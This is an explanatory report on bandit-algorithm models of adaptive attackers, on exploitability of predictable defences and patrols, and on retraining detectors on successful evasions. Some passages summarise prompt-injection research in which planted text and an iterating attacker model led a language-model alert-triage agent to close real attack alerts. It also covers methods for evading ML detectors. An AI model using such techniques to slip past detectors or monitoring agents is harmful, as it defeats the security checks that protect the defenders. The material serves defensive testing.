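# Multi-armed bandit models of adaptive attackers and the retraining of detectors on their best responses

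## Detectors, adaptive attackers and multi-armed bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. Over time, the learner shifts towards the options that work better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the idea to a 1933 paper on clinical trials, where a doctor has to decide which treatment the next patient gets. Websites now use it to choose advertisements. Security researchers use the learner to simulate an attacker, with ways of attacking as the options and getting past a defence as the reward. If the simulated attacker does well, the defence probably has a regularity that a real opponent could also find, and the defender can train on the attacks that succeeded.

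### Detectors and their errors

The defence here is a detector, which scores how suspicious an input or action (a file, a login, a message to a chatbot) looks and flags it as an attack when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is a harmless input that the detector flags, and a missed attack is a real one whose score stays under the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The share of attacks a detector catches therefore means little without its false alarm rate, since a detector could catch every attack by flagging every input.

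Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, illustrates how sharply detection can fall when false alarms are limited. Canale simulated the logs of a large cloud provider, planted 26 types of attack in them and compared several detection methods. The simplest method, which matches single events against 29 known-bad patterns, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Analysts have time to read only some alerts, so Canale also tested the method with only its highest-scoring alerts, up to the point where false alarms reached 100 a day. It then found 1% of the attacks. A method that adds up weak signals across linked accounts and machines found 71% with 19 false alarms a day. These results are probably best cases, because the simulation assumes that every system keeps complete logs.

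### An opponent who tries again

Researchers usually evaluate a detector on a test set, a labelled sample of attacks and harmless inputs held out of training. The result estimates the error rate on future inputs that resemble the sample, but an attacker has a strong incentive to send different ones.

*An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2014) measured how much worse a detector performs against an adaptive attacker. The detector was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about 124 measured features of a website. On 40 days of data it was 99.68% accurate, missing 0.79% of malicious sites and raising false alarms on 0.14% of harmless ones. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew the tree and altered an average of six or seven features of each malicious site. The same detector missed 87.6% or 89.1% of the altered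 sites, depending on how the attacker chose the alterations. The experiment changed recorded features rather than live websites, but under constraints meant to keep each attack working.

An attacker may not know the detector's rules, but can make up for much of that by trying repeatedly. At the miss rate of 0.79%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 55% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent. The detector may block every near-copy of something it has already blocked, which lowers the chance of success, while the attacker may learn from the blocks, which raises it. An attacker who changes later attempts based on the results of earlier ones is called an adaptive attacker.

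Canale's study compares fixed and adaptive attacks fairly directly. Part of the system was a language model that read alerts and closed those it classified as harmless. Canale first planted ready-made instructions to the model in fields that an attacker could write to. These almost never worked: one of the two models tested closed a single case because of them, and the other closed none. In a second experiment, an attacking model wrote the text, received only the verdict and tried again. Against the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, it succeeded on 22% of the attacks at the first try and on 56% within eight tries. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded on 17% at the first try and on no more within four. These percentages exclude attacks that the models closed without any planted text, and they rest on only 27 and 24 cases respectively. Retrying can clearly help, but how often it does remains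 rather uncertain.

Researchers have repeatedly broken machine-learning defences by tailoring attacks to them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for language models that look up documents, lists several examples. Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed detection methods this way, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences from a single conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that an attack can also fail because it was badly built, making a detector look robust when nobody has seriously tested it. This applies to any simulated attacker, including a bandit.

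### The multi-armed bandit

Multi-armed bandits are named after the one-armed bandit, American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and must choose which one to play each time. Each machine is an arm, and what it pays is the reward. In the basic version in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner has K arms and T rounds, chooses one arm in each round, and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm only. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback. With full feedback, the learner also sees the rewards of the arms it didn't choose, as an investor can by looking up stocks she didn't buy. For an attacker, the simplest reward is 1 when the attack gets through and 0 when the detector blocks it. Each arm is then fully described by its probability of getting through.

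The learner can stay with the arm that has worked best so far (exploitation) or spend a round on one it knows less about (exploration). A learner that only exploits can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose arm A gets through 10% of the time and arm B 40%, and the attacker tries each once. There is a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6) that A succeeds and B fails. An attacker who then always plays the arm with the better average will never try B again, because B's average is zero and A's will stay above zero. This loses the attacker an average of 0.3 successes per round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest setting in which this conflict arises, since the choices are finite and trying one reveals nothing about the rest.

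Regret measures what the learner lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. It is the payoff missed by not playing the best single arm throughout. In Slivkins's notation,

R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ* is the largest of these averages, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms played in each round. Say three kinds of attack get through 10%, 25% and 40% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts spends 20, 20 and 60 on them. The expected number of successes is 2 + 5 + 24 = 31. Playing the best arm throughout would have given 40, so the regret is 9.

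Some regret is unavoidable. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* explains that, for A arms and T rounds, the best regret guarantee any learner can offer grows in proportion to √(AT). Ignoring constants, the bound for ten arms and 1,000 attempts is 100 lost successes, or a tenth of a success per attempt. For ten arms and 20 attempts, it is about 14 out of 20, which guarantees next to nothing. These are worst-case figures, and a learner often does better. But a real attacker may get only 20 attempts, and the theory is of little use there.

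### Where the rewards come from

With stochastic rewards, each play of an arm draws its reward independently from that arm's fixed probability distribution. This is roughly the situation of an attacker who faces a frozen detector and has a steady supply of similar targets.

In non-stationary bandits, the arms' average rewards change over time. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) separates sudden changes at unknown moments, called breakpoints, from gradual drift. For the attacker, an update to the detector would be a breakpoint. Because the best arm can change, Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, compare the learner with someone who plays the best arm at each moment, a harder standard than always playing the best single arm. The learners they study restart from time to time, discount old results or use only a recent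 window of results.

With adversarial rewards, the payoffs can be arbitrary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round, perhaps after watching how the gambler plays. They note that repeatedly playing an unknown game while seeing only one's own payoffs is the same problem. Bandit theory calls whoever sets the rewards the "adversary", so when the learner is an attacker, the adversary is the defender.

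Regret is also harder to interpret when the defender reacts. It compares the attacker's results with those of the best single arm, using the payoffs that actually occurred. If the attacker had played that arm in every round, the defender might have noticed and blocked it, which would have changed the payoffs.

### How well a bandit stands in for an attacker

Many attackers get the same feedback as a bandit algorithm. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-Malware*, built a bandit attacker against malware detectors because the workings of commercial antivirus products are hidden, their output is only a label, and an outsider gets a limited number of attempts. Earlier automated attackers planned sequences of changes to a file, with each choice depending on the previous ones. Song and colleagues instead treated each change as a separate arm. They argued that the order of most changes does not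 affect the resulting file, and that a model with less to learn achieves more in few attempts. When they reduced successful evasions to the necessary changes, usually only one or two remained, which supports the simplification, at least for those detectors and that set of changes.

The simplification leaves out planning. In Canale's simulation, an intruder uses a stolen session to get a credential, uses the credential to open another session, and reaches the data only at the end. A plain bandit cannot represent a step that brings no immediate reward but makes a later step possible. Researchers can define the whole chain as one arm, but then a person, rather than the algorithm, has planned the sequence.

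A bandit's arms are a list of attacks that somebody drew up, and it can only learn which of them work, so it doesn't invent attacks either. Song and colleagues' program loosens this limit a little by saving successful combinations of a change and its content as new arms. Canale's attacker is much freer because it composes new text at every attempt.

A basic bandit also fails to use some information that a person would. In Slivkins's example of a shop, a customer who refuses one price would also refuse any higher price. Likewise, if a detector blocks transfers above a certain size, a human attacker can infer from one blocked transfer that all larger ones would fail, while a basic bandit has to test each size as a separate arm. More elaborate versions of the model can use such structure, and others can limit the total number of tries or the resources spent. But a basic bandit is a fairly weak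 attacker, so a defender should worry if it gets through consistently, but learns much less if it fails.

### Four uses of similar words

Four largely unrelated kinds of research use the words "bandit", "attack" and "multi-armed" together. This report is about the bandit attacker, a simulated opponent that uses a bandit algorithm to choose among arms and learns only from its own outcomes. *MAB-Malware* is an example.

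The defender can also be the learner. A security team might treat the places it could inspect as arms and the intrusions it catches as rewards. A bandit attacker facing such a defender has arms whose rewards change as the defender learns.

Other researchers study attacks on bandit algorithms themselves. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024), an attacker sits between a learner and its environment and lowers the rewards that the learner sees for the arms the attacker wants it to avoid. A successful attack makes the learner play the attacker's chosen arm in almost every round, while the total tampering stays small relative to the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues also show that most published attacks of this type are easy to notice, because the rewards from a single arm stop looking like draws from one distribution.

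*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) uses "multi-armed attacks" for a test in which several attack methods each alter the same input. The testers discard the versions that fail to fool the target classifier, and the detector gets credit only if it catches all the rest. A detector that catches each of five versions 95% of the time, independently, catches all five only 77% of the time. Despite the name, the test doesn't involve a bandit, because nobody in it learns from one attempt to the next.

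### Testing, then training

Researchers who study bandit attackers first run the learner against the defence and record which arms get through, how often, and after how many attempts. They then check that the successful evasions are real attacks, label them, and use them to adjust or retrain the detector, so that it learns from an opponent that was responding to it as well as from past attacks. This retraining doesn't require a bandit. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), for instance, trains a detector of online influence campaigns on a graded series of learned opponents that develop alongside it. Xu and colleagues had earlier retrained their website detector on their own simulated evasions. When the attacker used the same method as the defender's simulation, retraining in the best configuration cut missed attacks from nearly 90% to about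 4% but raised false alarms from 0.14% to 2.9%. When the attacker used the other method, the detector retrained in that configuration still missed between 48% and 60% of attacks.

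## When a predictable defence can be exploited

A detector with fixed rules always gives the same verdict on the same input, so anyone who knows the rules can predict it perfectly. That helps an attacker only if the rules let some attack through. Predictability is how well an attacker can forecast the defence's next action from what they can observe. Exploitability is how much more a fully informed attacker gains against this defence than against the best possible one. A small game shows how much the two can differ.

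### A guard and three channels

In each round, a guard watches one of three equally valuable channels, such as network links. At the same time, an attacker picks a channel to attack, and the attack succeeds if the guard is watching a different one. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains 1 and the guard loses 1. If it fails, both get 0. The game is therefore zero-sum, because one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

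Suppose the guard chooses at random, with fixed probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. An attack on channel i then succeeds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The best response is the attack strategy that pays most against one given, fixed defence. Here it is to attack the channel that the guard watches least, which pays

1 − min(p₁, p₂, p₃).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3 and the best response gives the attacker an average payoff of at least 2/3. A guard who watches each channel with probability 1/3 holds the attacker to exactly 2/3. This is the game's minimax value, the lowest average payoff to which any defence can hold a fully informed attacker. The attacker can also secure 2/3 without knowing anything about the guard, by picking channels uniformly at random. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) gives the general rule that the two players' guarantees are equal in any two-player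 zero-sum game.

Exploitability is the payoff that a fully rational opponent can achieve above the game's minimax value (*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, 2021). If the guard watches the three channels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, attacks on them succeed with probabilities 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The best response is to attack the third channel every time. The minimax value is 0.667, so the exploitability is 0.9 − 0.667 = 0.233. Over 100 rounds, this guard loses about 23 more times than a uniform one.

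Uneven watching is a mistake here only because the channels are equally valuable. If a success on the first channel were worth 2, the best probabilities of watching each channel would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because an attack on any channel would then earn 0.8 on average (2 × 0.4 on the first, 1 × 0.8 on the others). Uniform watching would let the attacker earn an average of 1.33 on the first channel.

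A defence can also have low exploitability and lose often. The uniform guard has an exploitability of zero but loses two rounds in three. With a second guard, the minimax value would fall to 1/3. If the two guards left the three channels open with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their exploitability would be 0.167, but most defenders would prefer them to the single uniform guard because only half of the attacks would succeed.

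### Patterns in time

Suppose that the guard watches channels 1, 2 and 3 in a fixed rotation. Each channel gets a third of the guard's time, so an attacker who knows only these frequencies can expect to succeed at most 2/3 of the time. An attacker who also knows the remainder when the round number is divided by 3 knows where the guard will be, and always succeeds. The exploitability is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, the highest possible in this game.

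Counting how often the guard watches each channel would not reveal this weakness. A basic bandit attacker whose arms are the three channels could easily miss it too, because each arm has an average reward of 2/3 and no arm represents "channel 2 in every third round".

A partly random guard can be as exploitable as a fully predictable one, because the attacker only needs to know one channel that the guard won't watch. Suppose a guard watches one of three channels at a time, never watches the same one twice in a row, and flips a coin to choose between the other two. An attacker who saw which channel the guard watched last can guess the next one correctly only half of the time, but can always succeed by attacking the channel the guard has just left.

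The table compares the four guards, assuming the attacker knows each guard's rule and past positions. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about the guard's next position, in bits.

| Guard | Best guess of next position is right | Entropy per round | Attacker's best payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 33% | 1.58 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% | 1.30 | 0.9 | 0.233 |
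| Never the same channel twice in a row | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Fixed rotation | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

The two measures of predictability rank the middle rows in opposite orders. The guard who never repeats a channel is harder to guess than the one with uneven probabilities, but has lower entropy. Neither measure distinguishes the last two guards by how much an attacker can gain from them, so a defender has to calculate or estimate the attacker's best response to find that out.

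Real attackers have to learn the pattern first, and usually have limited time. Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, simulated this with teams of patrolling robots. Their attacker gets one attempt, which succeeds if the location it attacks stays unvisited for a set period. By watching the robots, it trains a neural network from scratch to predict which locations will stay unvisited for long enough. They tested it against three leading patrol strategies and a random one, with 1 to 12 robots on three maps, and report that it outperformed existing attacker models. This attacker gets much more feedback than a bandit, because it can observe afterwards whether an attack on each location would have worked.

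Ward and colleagues also included an attacker with full knowledge of the patrol strategy. Against a deterministic patrol, it can predict perfectly whether an attack will succeed. Against random patrols, they let it foresee the random moves as well, which they acknowledge is impossible in reality. This gives a useful upper bound on an attacker's success, but exploitability assumes an attacker who knows only the probabilities. In the three-channel game, that attacker succeeds 2/3 of the time against the uniform guard, while one who could foresee the guard's random choices would always succeed.

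### Predictable defences that are not exploitable

The uniform guard could publish its probabilities and lose nothing, as long as the result of each draw stays secret until the round is over, because an attacker who knows the probabilities still doesn't know the guard's next move.

A defence can be predictable without being exploitable. If the defender puts a reliable sensor on all three channels, the attacker knows exactly what the defence will do and still fails every time. The attacker's best response has a payoff of zero, which is also the minimax value of the new game, so the exploitability is zero. A detector that flags every input also catches every attack, but it is usually no longer the best defence once the payoffs include a penalty for false alarms.

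The minimax value is generally unknown for real detectors. The best response to Xu and colleagues' website detector evaded it at a rate of at least 0.891, the detector's worst miss rate, but how much of this is exploitability depends on how well the best possible detector would do against an equally informed attacker. Evasion rates are easier to measure, but a simulated attacker's rate is only a lower bound on the rate that the best response with the same budget would achieve.

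### A defender who learns

*Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) defines the exploitability of a fixed strategy as the opponent's potential gain from switching to a best response. A defender who adjusts to past attacks may remove a weakness after an attacker finds it. But if the defender's learning rule is deterministic, an attacker who knows the rule and the history can calculate the defender's next move.

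Chen, Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026). In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker observes it before choosing what to attack. Researchers use this model widely for patrols. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026), for instance, assumes a saboteur will strike wherever the chosen patrol would take longest to discover the damage.

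In the example, the defender has one unit of protection to divide between two targets as probabilities. The defender gains 1/4 for stopping an attack on target 1 and 1 for stopping an attack on target 2, and loses 1/4 for each successful attack. The attacker gains 1/2 for a successful attack on target 1 and 1 for a successful attack on target 2. In some rounds the attacker hits one target and in others both, and the defender has to choose how to divide the protection before knowing which.

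Only two defences matter:

- A always protects target 2. An attacker who hits one target picks target 1, and the defender gets −1/4. An attacker who hits both succeeds on target 1 and fails on target 2, so the defender gets −1/4 + 1 = 3/4.
- B protects target 1 with probability 1/3 and target 2 with probability 2/3. Both targets are then worth 1/3 to an attacker who hits only one. Chen and colleagues assume that ties go the defender's way, so this attacker picks target 2 and the defender gets 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12. When the attacker hits both, target 1 adds an average of −1/12 and the defender gets 1/2.

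Let q₁ be the share of past rounds in which the attacker hit one target and q₂ the share in which the attacker hit both. Against this mixture, A does better than B when

−q₁/4 + 3q₂/4 > 7q₁/12 + q₂/2.

Collecting terms gives q₂/4 > 10q₁/12, or q₂ > (10/3)q₁. Because q₁ and q₂ add up to 1, the defender should switch to A when the attacker has hit both targets in more than 10 of every 13 rounds (about 77%).

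A defender who always plays the better response to past frequencies uses a rule called follow-the-leader. To exploit it, the attacker repeats a 13-round cycle, hitting one target in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and both in the other ten. After round 1 the attacker has always hit both targets, so the defender plays A in round 2, when the attacker hits only one. That lowers q₂ to 1/2, and the defender plays B for the next three rounds, in which the attacker hits both. By the end of round 5, q₂ has risen to 4/5, so the defender returns to A for round 6, when the attacker again hits only one target. The same thing happens in round 10. After round 13, q₂ is exactly 10/13, the defender's switching point, so every later cycle goes the same way.

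From round 2 onwards, the defender plays the worse defence in every round of the cycle. (Chen and colleagues count five wrong rounds, because they compare the defender's choice with the one it would have made if the current attack were already in its records.) Playing A throughout would earn 3 × (−1/4) + 10 × 3/4 = 27/4 per cycle, and playing B throughout would earn the same. Follow-the-leader earns 3 × (−1/4) + 9 × 1/2 + 3/4 = 9/2 if it plays A in round 1, where past frequencies don't favour either defence, and slightly less if it plays B. It therefore earns at least 9/4, or a third, less per cycle than either fixed defence.

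Chen and colleagues measure this loss as the defender's regret and prove that it grows linearly, by at least 9/4 every 13 rounds. More data doesn't help the defender, because the attacker keeps the frequencies close to the switching point. The attacker also gains from the cycle, although the game isn't zero-sum. Under the same payoffs, the cycle earns the attacker about 8 per 13 rounds, while hitting both targets every time would lead the defender to settle on A and earn the attacker 6.5.

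As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose adding random noise to the past frequencies before calculating the response. Near the switching point, the noise makes the choice between A and B hard to forecast. The attacker may know the whole history but has to fix the number of targets before the defender draws the noise. Under that condition, the expected regret grows no faster than √T over T rounds. For this example, their bound is about 13.9√T, which is smaller than the loss of follow-the-leader only after about 6,400 rounds. The actual regret may be well below the bound, but the bound guarantees little in a short contest.

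A defender who always played B would also avoid the trap. In the experiments, a baseline that settled on B did better against this cycle than the randomised algorithm. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the construction, in which B happens to be as good as any fixed defence. The example is a worst case for one learning rule, and doesn't show that real attackers could find such a cycle without knowing the rule and the payoffs.

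*Adversarial Bandits*, a tutorial for the bayesianbandits software library, gives a simpler demonstration. Learners play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that usually counters their most frequent recent move. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours the arm with the highest plausible average reward, scored −288 over 5,000 rounds. Uniform random play scored 92, and EXP3-IX, a bandit algorithm that keeps randomising, scored 90. Uniform play has an expected score of zero and a standard deviation of about 58 over that many rounds, so the two positive scores are probably luck. UCB's loss is too large to be luck, even though it comes from a single run.

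The tutorial also includes an opponent who doesn't adapt and plays rock 70% of the time. Against this opponent, UCB scored 1,208 in 2,000 rounds, while EXP3-IX, which keeps randomising, scored only 750. A defender who randomises against an attacker who never learns likewise gives up some easy gains.

### What randomness costs a patrol

In the three-channel game, the guard loses nothing by randomising, because it can switch to any channel without penalty and every attack lasts one round. Patrols, however, have to travel, and the damage from an attack may grow with time. *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who chooses where to attack, when to start and how long to stay. The attacker collects a reward in every time step and is penalised if the patroller arrives before the attack ends.

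In a version of the three-channel game adapted to these rules, the guard walks between three sites, each one step from the others, and the attacker earns 1 per step, including the step in which the guard arrives. A rotating guard returns to each site every third step. A random guard picks any of the three sites at each step, including the current one, and also returns every third step on average. The table gives the attacker's best expected payoff for different penalties.

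| Penalty if caught | Rotation, attacker sees the guard | Random, attacker sees the guard | Rotation, attacker sees nothing | Random, attacker sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the attacker stays until the guard arrives. An attacker who sees nothing arrives at a random point in the rotation and has one, two or three steps, with an average of two. Against the random guard the average is three, because the guard may stay away from a site for much longer than a full rotation, so randomness makes this defence worse. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed cycle through all the sites is optimal when there is no penalty, rewards are constant, travel times are equal and the attacker can't see the patroller.

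An attacker who can see the rotating guard starts just after the guard leaves, stays for two steps and escapes the penalty, however large it is. Against the random guard, each further step brings a reward of 1 and a one-in-three chance of incurring the penalty, so attacking is no longer worthwhile once the penalty reaches 3. In this example, randomness helps the defender when the attacker can see the guard and the penalty is greater than the reward for one step. The rotation is never worse here against an attacker who sees nothing, although Yang and colleagues argue that high penalties favour randomness even in that case.

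On a larger map, a patroller can mix the two approaches. One of Yang and colleagues' algorithms starts from a short tour of all the sites but visits each site only with probability α. On average, a site waits 1/α tours between visits. At α = 0.5, the average wait is two tours, and about 3% of waits are longer than five. When rewards are constant and α is close to 1, the researchers' bound on what an attacker could collect between visits is within a constant factor of the efficient tour. The bound grows with n log n for n sites if α is below 1/n, where the schedule is most random, and with log n if α is a fixed value in between.

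In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the most random patrol could be extremely inefficient. With 100 sites, no penalty and an attacker who could see the patroller, the attacker's payoff was about 175 times as high as under an efficient fixed route. With 50 sites, the ratio was only 1.2. Raising the penalty lowered the attacker's payoff under every schedule. Of the four algorithms they propose, the one that reached the highest randomness did best when the penalty was high and the attacker could observe the patroller, but none was best in every setting.

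A patrol's movements can also be random while its arrival times stay fairly predictable. *Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (Le, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intruder can time an attack to fit between visits if the intervals vary little. It proposes a surprise index based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the waiting time divided by its mean. Maximising the index favours patrols that return quickly on average but at irregular intervals. For the return time to a single channel in the original game, the coefficient is 0 for the rotating guard, 0.47 for the guard who never repeats a channel and 0.82 for the uniform guard, although all three return every third round on average. The guard who never repeats a channel still loses every round to an attacker who knows the rule, because a one-round attack on the channel just visited always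 succeeds, however irregular the later visits are.

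## Testing a defence with a bandit attacker

The attacks a bandit attacker finds depend heavily on which actions the researcher allows and what the attacker can observe. Its success rate means little unless the researcher compares it with the rate that the best possible defence would allow.

### Setting up the test

Researchers use the word "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on language-model agents, calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if it knows how the defence works, and "iterative-adaptive" if it refines its attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. A bandit attacker is iterative-adaptive, and its only initial knowledge of the defence is what the tester builds into its arms.

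The number of arms has to suit the number of attempts available. With 200 attempts, three arms can be tried about 67 times each, but 50 arms can be tried only four times each. An arm that gets through 40% of the time has a 13% chance of failing four times in a row, so a learner with 50 arms could easily give up on a good one.

A reward of 1 for each success suits an attacker who wants as many successes as possible, but some attackers need only one per target. Suppose arms A and B work on the same 60% of targets, while C works on a different 30%. An attacker who tries A and then B gets into 60% of the targets, and one who tries A and then C gets into 90%. A bandit that ranks arms by their average reward would still put B ahead of C.

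The tester also decides when the attacker learns the result of each attempt. A bank may reverse a fraudulent payment days after approving it, so the attacker may have to choose further attempts before knowing how the earlier ones turned out. A learner that always picks the arm with the highest score will repeat the same arm until new results arrive, unless the tester counts pending attempts in the score, while a learner that chooses at random will spread its attempts across arms either way.

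The defence may also keep a record of earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which one language model attacks another, the attacker keeps its history for up to 15 rounds, but the defender starts a new session each round. This represents an attacker who can open a new conversation after every failure. If a real defence can link the attempts, for instance because they come from the same account, the test should let it do so.

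The learner may receive some context before it chooses, such as the time of day or the guard's last known position. This context should include only what a real attacker could observe. Otherwise, the learner may exploit a pattern that nobody outside the organisation can see.

### UCB1, Thompson sampling and EXP3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, which tries every arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest index:

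index of arm j = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the arm's average reward so far, nⱼ is the number of times the learner has played it, and n is the total number of plays. The second term is large for arms with few plays. It also grows slowly while an arm goes unplayed, so UCB1 eventually plays every arm again.

Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021), a study of attacks on classifiers, uses the standard version for rewards of 0 or 1. Every arm starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats all success rates as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, an arm's distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). In each round, the learner draws a random number from every arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

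Take the guard from the three-channel game who watches the channels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the attacker has tried each channel ten times, with 4, 7 and 9 successes. The second term in UCB1 is √(2 ln 30 / 10), or about 0.82, for all three channels.

| Channel | True success rate | Successes in 10 tries | UCB1 index | Beta distribution | Its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.22 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.417 |
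| 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 1.52 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.72 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 |

UCB1 will attack channel 3 next. If that channel keeps succeeding about 90% of the time, UCB1 goes back to channel 2 after about eight more attempts. Thompson sampling has about an 84% chance of attacking channel 3 next, and nearly all of the remaining probability is on channel 2.

Both learners suit a defence whose success rates stay the same. Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's expected regret after n plays is at most

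8 Σ (ln n)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's average reward and the best arm's, and the sums run over the arms that are worse than the best. The gaps here are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bound for 200 attempts is about 300 lost successes, which is more than the number of attempts. It guarantees a better result than random attacks only after about 1,800 attempts. Actual performance should be far better. If every channel paid exactly its average in each round, UCB1 would attack the three channels about 18, 46 and 136 times in 200 attempts. It would succeed about 162 times, including 83 of the last 100.

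If the defence can change arbitrarily or react, EXP3 is a safer choice. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give each of the K arms a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. The learner then repeats three steps:

1. It draws an arm at random, with probabilities pᵢ = (1 − γ) wᵢ / Σw + γ/K. The constant γ sets how much it explores.
2. It divides the reward by the probability of the arm it played, which gives an estimate x̂ᵢ. The estimate for every other arm is zero.
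3. It multiplies each arm's weight by exp(γ x̂ᵢ / K).

EXP3 divides each reward by the probability of selecting that arm, which compensates for playing some arms rarely. If an arm has a 10% chance of selection, its reward is multiplied by ten in the estimates whenever it is played.

For three arms and 200 attempts, the recommended γ is about 0.1. If the first attack succeeds, the chosen arm's estimated reward is 3 and its weight rises to e^0.1, or 1.105. This raises the probability of choosing that arm again from 33.3% to only 35.4%, so EXP3 learns slowly. The regret bound is 2.63√(TK ln K), or about 68 successes here. The best arm would give 180 successes, so the bound guarantees only 112, fewer than the 133 expected from a random attacker. The guarantee is more useful in the long run, because EXP3's average payoff against any defender approaches at least the minimax value, even though the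 learner doesn't know the game.

### Learners with context or a short memory

The basic versions of these learners keep only one record per channel. Against the rotating guard, each record converges to 2/3 if the attacker's timing is unrelated to the guard's.

A deterministic learner may synchronise with the guard by accident. Suppose that UCB1 breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered channel, so it first attacks channels 1, 2 and 3 in order. If the guard also starts at channel 1, all three attacks fail and the indices remain tied, so UCB1 repeats the same order and fails forever. If the guard starts at channel 2 or 3, the indices also remain tied, but every attack succeeds. The average over the three starting positions is again 2/3, but a tester who ran only one of them would conclude that the guard is either perfect or useless. The test should therefore start the defence at different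 points in its schedule.

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees features before each choice, and the expected reward depends on them. *Learning to Attack* (2026) writes the reward as h(x) plus random noise, where x is a list of numbers describing the chosen arm in the current round and h is a function the learner doesn't know. For the rotation, the simplest contextual learner keeps a separate record for each remainder when the round number is divided by 3. For each remainder, two channels always succeed and one always fails, so a learner that stays with whatever works needs at most three failures to learn the whole pattern.

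Adding context gives the attacker more success rates to estimate. If the context is the hour of the day and there are ten kinds of attack, there are 240 rates, and 200 attempts can't cover every combination even once. Contextual learners for real problems therefore usually assume that similar contexts have similar rewards. Another option is to give the learner a pool of complete strategies, such as "attack the channel that the guard has just left", and let it find the best one. An extension of EXP3 does this with a regret bound that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so the pool can be large.

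A sliding-window learner averages only its most recent attempts, which suits a defence that changes occasionally. Suppose an attacker has tried channel 3 eighty times with a 90% success rate, and the guard then changes so that only 40% of attacks on that channel succeed. If the attacker keeps attacking channel 3, its average over all attempts takes about 53 more tries to fall below channel 2's 70%. An average over the last 30 attempts takes about 12. But averages over 30 attempts are noisy, so against an unchanging defence this learner keeps making mistakes that UCB1 would eventually stop making.

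### Measuring the gain

The attacker's early attempts are mostly exploration, so the tester measures its success rate in late rounds and compares it with the minimax value, a random attacker's success rate and, where possible, the payoff of the best response. The random attacker's rate shows how much success comes from the arms themselves, without any learning.

For the uneven guard, the three benchmarks are 0.667, 0.667 and 0.9. In the idealised run above, UCB1 succeeded in 83 of its last 100 attempts, which is about 70% of the possible gain from 0.667 to 0.9.

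The random attacker's success rate equals the minimax value here only because the guard always watches exactly one channel. Suppose instead that a permanent sensor on channel 1 catches every attack, and the guard divides its time equally between the other two channels. A random attacker then succeeds a third of the time, and a learner that avoids channel 1 succeeds half of the time. No defence with these resources could do better, so the minimax value is 1/2 and the exploitability is zero, even though the learner beats the random attacker. When the minimax value is unknown, a gain over random attacks shows that some attacks work better than others, but not that a better defence is possible.

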